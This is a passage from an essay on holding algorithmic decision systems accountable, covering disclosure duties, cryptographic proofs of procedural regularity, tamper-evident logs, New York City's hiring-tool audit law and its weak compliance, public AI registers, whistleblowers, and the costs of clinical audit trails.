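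A regulator could require some of the third stage from the start, and Cofone and Strandburg often prefer this for data sources and the model's objective. Under their scheme, nobody needs evidence of wrongdoing to get these early disclosures. That would help people like the families suing over nH Predict, who needed some evidence about the software before a court would order the insurer to produce more.

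One objection is that developers often cannot calculate true error rates, because nobody knows what the right decisions were. Cofone and Strandburg reply that a developer can publish an estimate and its method, and that a hospital can count how many patients in each group the score flags without knowing who was ill. The second reply is weaker, since a score might flag more older patients because more of them deteriorate. But a large unexplained difference between groups is still a reasonable basis for questions. A legal duty to publish error rates would also give developers a reason to collect better data.

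A more serious weakness is that the developer may choose the data for its own error profile. Outside auditors help only if they are independent. Cofone and Strandburg accept that auditors and agencies have their own interests, and advise paying attention to who funds an auditor. They also point out that a good auditor may need to understand both medicine and data science.

### Proving that a rule was followed

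Even if the insurer that approved 16 days of rehabilitation has a good reason to keep its rule secret, the patient may suspect that it used a harsher rule for her or made one up after she complained. Its log would not rule this out, because someone could have rewritten the file. Publishing the source code would not prove that the insurer had used that code for her request.

Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, describe how an organisation could answer her without revealing the rule. They want it to prove "procedural regularity", meaning that it applied the same rule to everyone and did not design the rule to disadvantage her in particular. The insurer could do this in four steps:

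1. Before any requests arrive, it publishes a cryptographic commitment to its rule. This is a string of characters that works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the rule from it, but the insurer cannot later substitute a different rule.
2. When it decides the patient's request, it makes similar commitments to her data and to the decision, and lets her check both.
3. It gives her a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the sealed rule, applied to her data, produces 16 days.
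4. She checks the proof with software. If a court or regulator doubts that the rule is fair, it can order the insurer to open the envelope.

*Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes combining commitments and zero-knowledge proofs in audit logs that the public can check for tampering.

These methods are especially useful when a decision involves chance. The United States allocates some visas by lottery, and a corrupt official could rerun the draw until a friend won. Inspecting the program would not expose him, because an honest draw could have produced the same result. Kroll and colleagues propose that the government commit to its procedure in advance and use random numbers that no interested party can control.

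The insurer's proof would still be valid if the insurer's rule were terrible or a clerk had typed in the wrong age. The patient also couldn't learn from it whether the claims officer had read her doctor's letter. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can be inefficient for some applications, and a proof about a large neural network takes far more computing than one about a short rule.

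A hospital could more easily adopt the kind of log that *ClinGuard* proposes. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain. The hospital could still rebuild the whole chain undetected unless it regularly deposited a fingerprint with an outsider. The chain also protects an entry only once it is written, so it cannot show whether a doctor made up the first plan she recorded.

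### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has tried compulsory audits. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021*, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants.

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio. If software advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 45% divided by 50%, or 0.9. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. The city's law does not set a minimum ratio for employers.

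Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for the required documents from 391 employers, and the students found audits from 18 and notices from 13. By September 2024 about 25 companies had filed audits, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if its output outweighs every other factor or can overrule a human's conclusion. Two employers could use identical software but give it different weight, and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether one was required. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* reports that some companies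 put their audits aside because they believed they had enough human involvement.

Employers also had good reason to avoid an audit, because publishing one could help someone bring a discrimination lawsuit. A lawsuit could cost much more than the maximum fine, which Wright and colleagues calculate at $547,500 a year.

The city did little to change this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found few problems, while the comptroller found 17 potential violations. DCI sells the audits the law requires, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.

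### What the published audits tested

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all. Just over half reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8, so the law did reveal some possible problems.

However, 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the earlier example, suppose another 100 applicants had not stated their sex. If they were all women and the software rejected every one, the women's selection rate would be 45 out of 200, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.9 to 0.45. If the software advanced them all, the ratio would rise to 1.45. On similarly extreme assumptions, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might have been below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data resembled the others in race and sex, the share fell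 to 28%. The researchers accept that the extreme case is unlikely, but an employer with this much missing data cannot claim that its audit ruled out bias.

A few audits hardly tested the software. The city lets auditors use test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores tend to be similar for every group, however biased the software is.

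Tools were also hard to track over time. Some employers or auditors replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, and reports often omitted the tool's version number, so a ratio might have improved because the developer fixed the software or only because the auditor used different data. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit audits to a central public collection, keep the old ones, and identify the version tested. *Auditing Work*, based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law has not created an effective auditing regime, partly because it does not clearly define which tools it covers or who counts as an independent auditor.

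New York City's audit law had three faults that another law could avoid. It let employers decide whether they were covered, relied largely on complaints from applicants who often did not know that software had screened them, and set no minimum standard for audit results. A law without those faults might work, though New York's experience does not show how well.

### Public registers

People can't ask for an audit of a system they don't know exists. Some governments now publish lists of the AI they use. New York State released its first list in December 2025, which contained 19 programs from 13 of the state's roughly 100 agencies (Zou, 2026, *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*).

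The list included Google Translate but left out the facial recognition that the motor vehicles department has used since 2010 to detect fraud. Two agencies used the threat-monitoring service Dataminr, but the list named only one of them as a user. Agencies reported their own systems, and the state's technology office published the list with a warning that it had not independently validated the entries. Agencies could also ask to withhold tools for privacy or safety reasons, so some omissions may have been legitimate.

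The policy's wording caused some of the confusion. Agencies had to report AI that "directly impacts the public", and officials could reasonably disagree about whether that includes software that determines which applications staff read first. California reported that none of its agencies had used AI in a high-risk way, despite public controversies over several programs. Critics of New York's list told Zou that the US federal government does better, partly because it gives agencies more detailed criteria and reviews their answers in several stages.

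New York City has a separate register with similar problems. In August 2026 the state comptroller found that the city still lacked a complete inventory and a formal process for public complaints, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The city had listed a record number of tools that year, but it depended on agencies to report them. Smart Cities Dive reports that the city had also not finished developing requirements for approving tools or monitoring their accuracy and bias. The city was supposed to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June. By late August it had budgeted for six positions but announced nothing further.

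Zou discovered the missing Dataminr entry by checking state contracts. A government could run a similar check every year by comparing its register with what its agencies have bought. The comparison would miss free tools and features that a supplier added in an update, but it would not depend on each agency's view of what counts as AI. A hospital could compare its own list with its software invoices.

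### Employees who report a problem

Some important facts never appear in a register or an audit. Practice Fusion's sales staff, for example, knew that the opioid alert was meant to increase sales, but an outsider could not have learned this from the contract or the code.

Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people should not look only to the state to hold companies accountable, partly because trade secrecy keeps outsiders from examining their algorithms. She proposes stronger protection for whistleblowers, among other alternatives. Her main example is Christopher Wylie, who revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from about 50 million Facebook profiles. He risked being sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and his account led to federal inquiries.

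In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already gives employees immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. But an engineer who thinks her employer's sepsis score misses too many patients may not suspect anything illegal, and the immunity would not cover her if she told a newspaper.

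Employees can be mistaken or hold a grudge, and many see only part of a project, so a regulator should treat an employee's report as a reason to investigate. Even an incomplete report can help the regulator work out which emails to ask for. But whistleblowing is a poor substitute for routine records, since it depends on someone noticing the problem and being willing to risk her career.

### What the records would cost

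Clinicians would bear the most obvious burden. If a doctor receives 60 recommendations in a shift and spends 20 seconds recording her first judgment each time, she loses 20 minutes with patients. She would probably start typing whatever let her move on. Singh and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, so clinicians required to explain every override would enter a great many reasons with very little thought.

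A hospital could ask for the first judgment in only one case in ten, chosen at random, which would cut the 20 minutes to two. But it would then need about 10,000 cases to record 24 harmful changes like those in the example. It could also use information it already has. If a doctor enters a discharge order, opens the score and then cancels the order, the computer can record the change without asking her anything.

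The trail also puts patients' privacy at risk. It adds new information about them, including predictions they may never have heard about, and more people would have a reason to read it. De Laat considers the risk of leaking sensitive data one of the main objections to publishing the datasets behind a model. *ClinGuard* includes pointers to the patient's record and a fingerprint of the data the software received. Pointers avoid making another copy of the data, but if someone later corrects the record, the fingerprint can show only that it has changed. The hospital must also keep the old values so that a reviewer can rerun the model.

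Doctors may also write the record to protect themselves. If a doctor fears that a lawyer will use a rejected alert against her, she may look at the software's answer before recording her "first" judgment. Hospitals could reduce this pressure by using the first judgments only to study the software, not in disciplinary cases or lawsuits. But a widow suing over her husband's death might need that entry. One compromise would give patients the automatic record of what the software displayed and what the doctor ordered, and protect only the first judgments that the hospital collects from its random sample.

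A hospital could also fill in all nine entries for every patient and never examine them, much as some New York employers published audits that tested almost nothing. To prevent this, an outside auditor could choose the cases, compare the entries with the patients' charts, and ask independent doctors to judge the diagnoses without seeing the AI's answers. The auditor would also need to report to someone who can switch the software off. Bank supervisors likewise want the people who challenge a model to have the power to get it changed.
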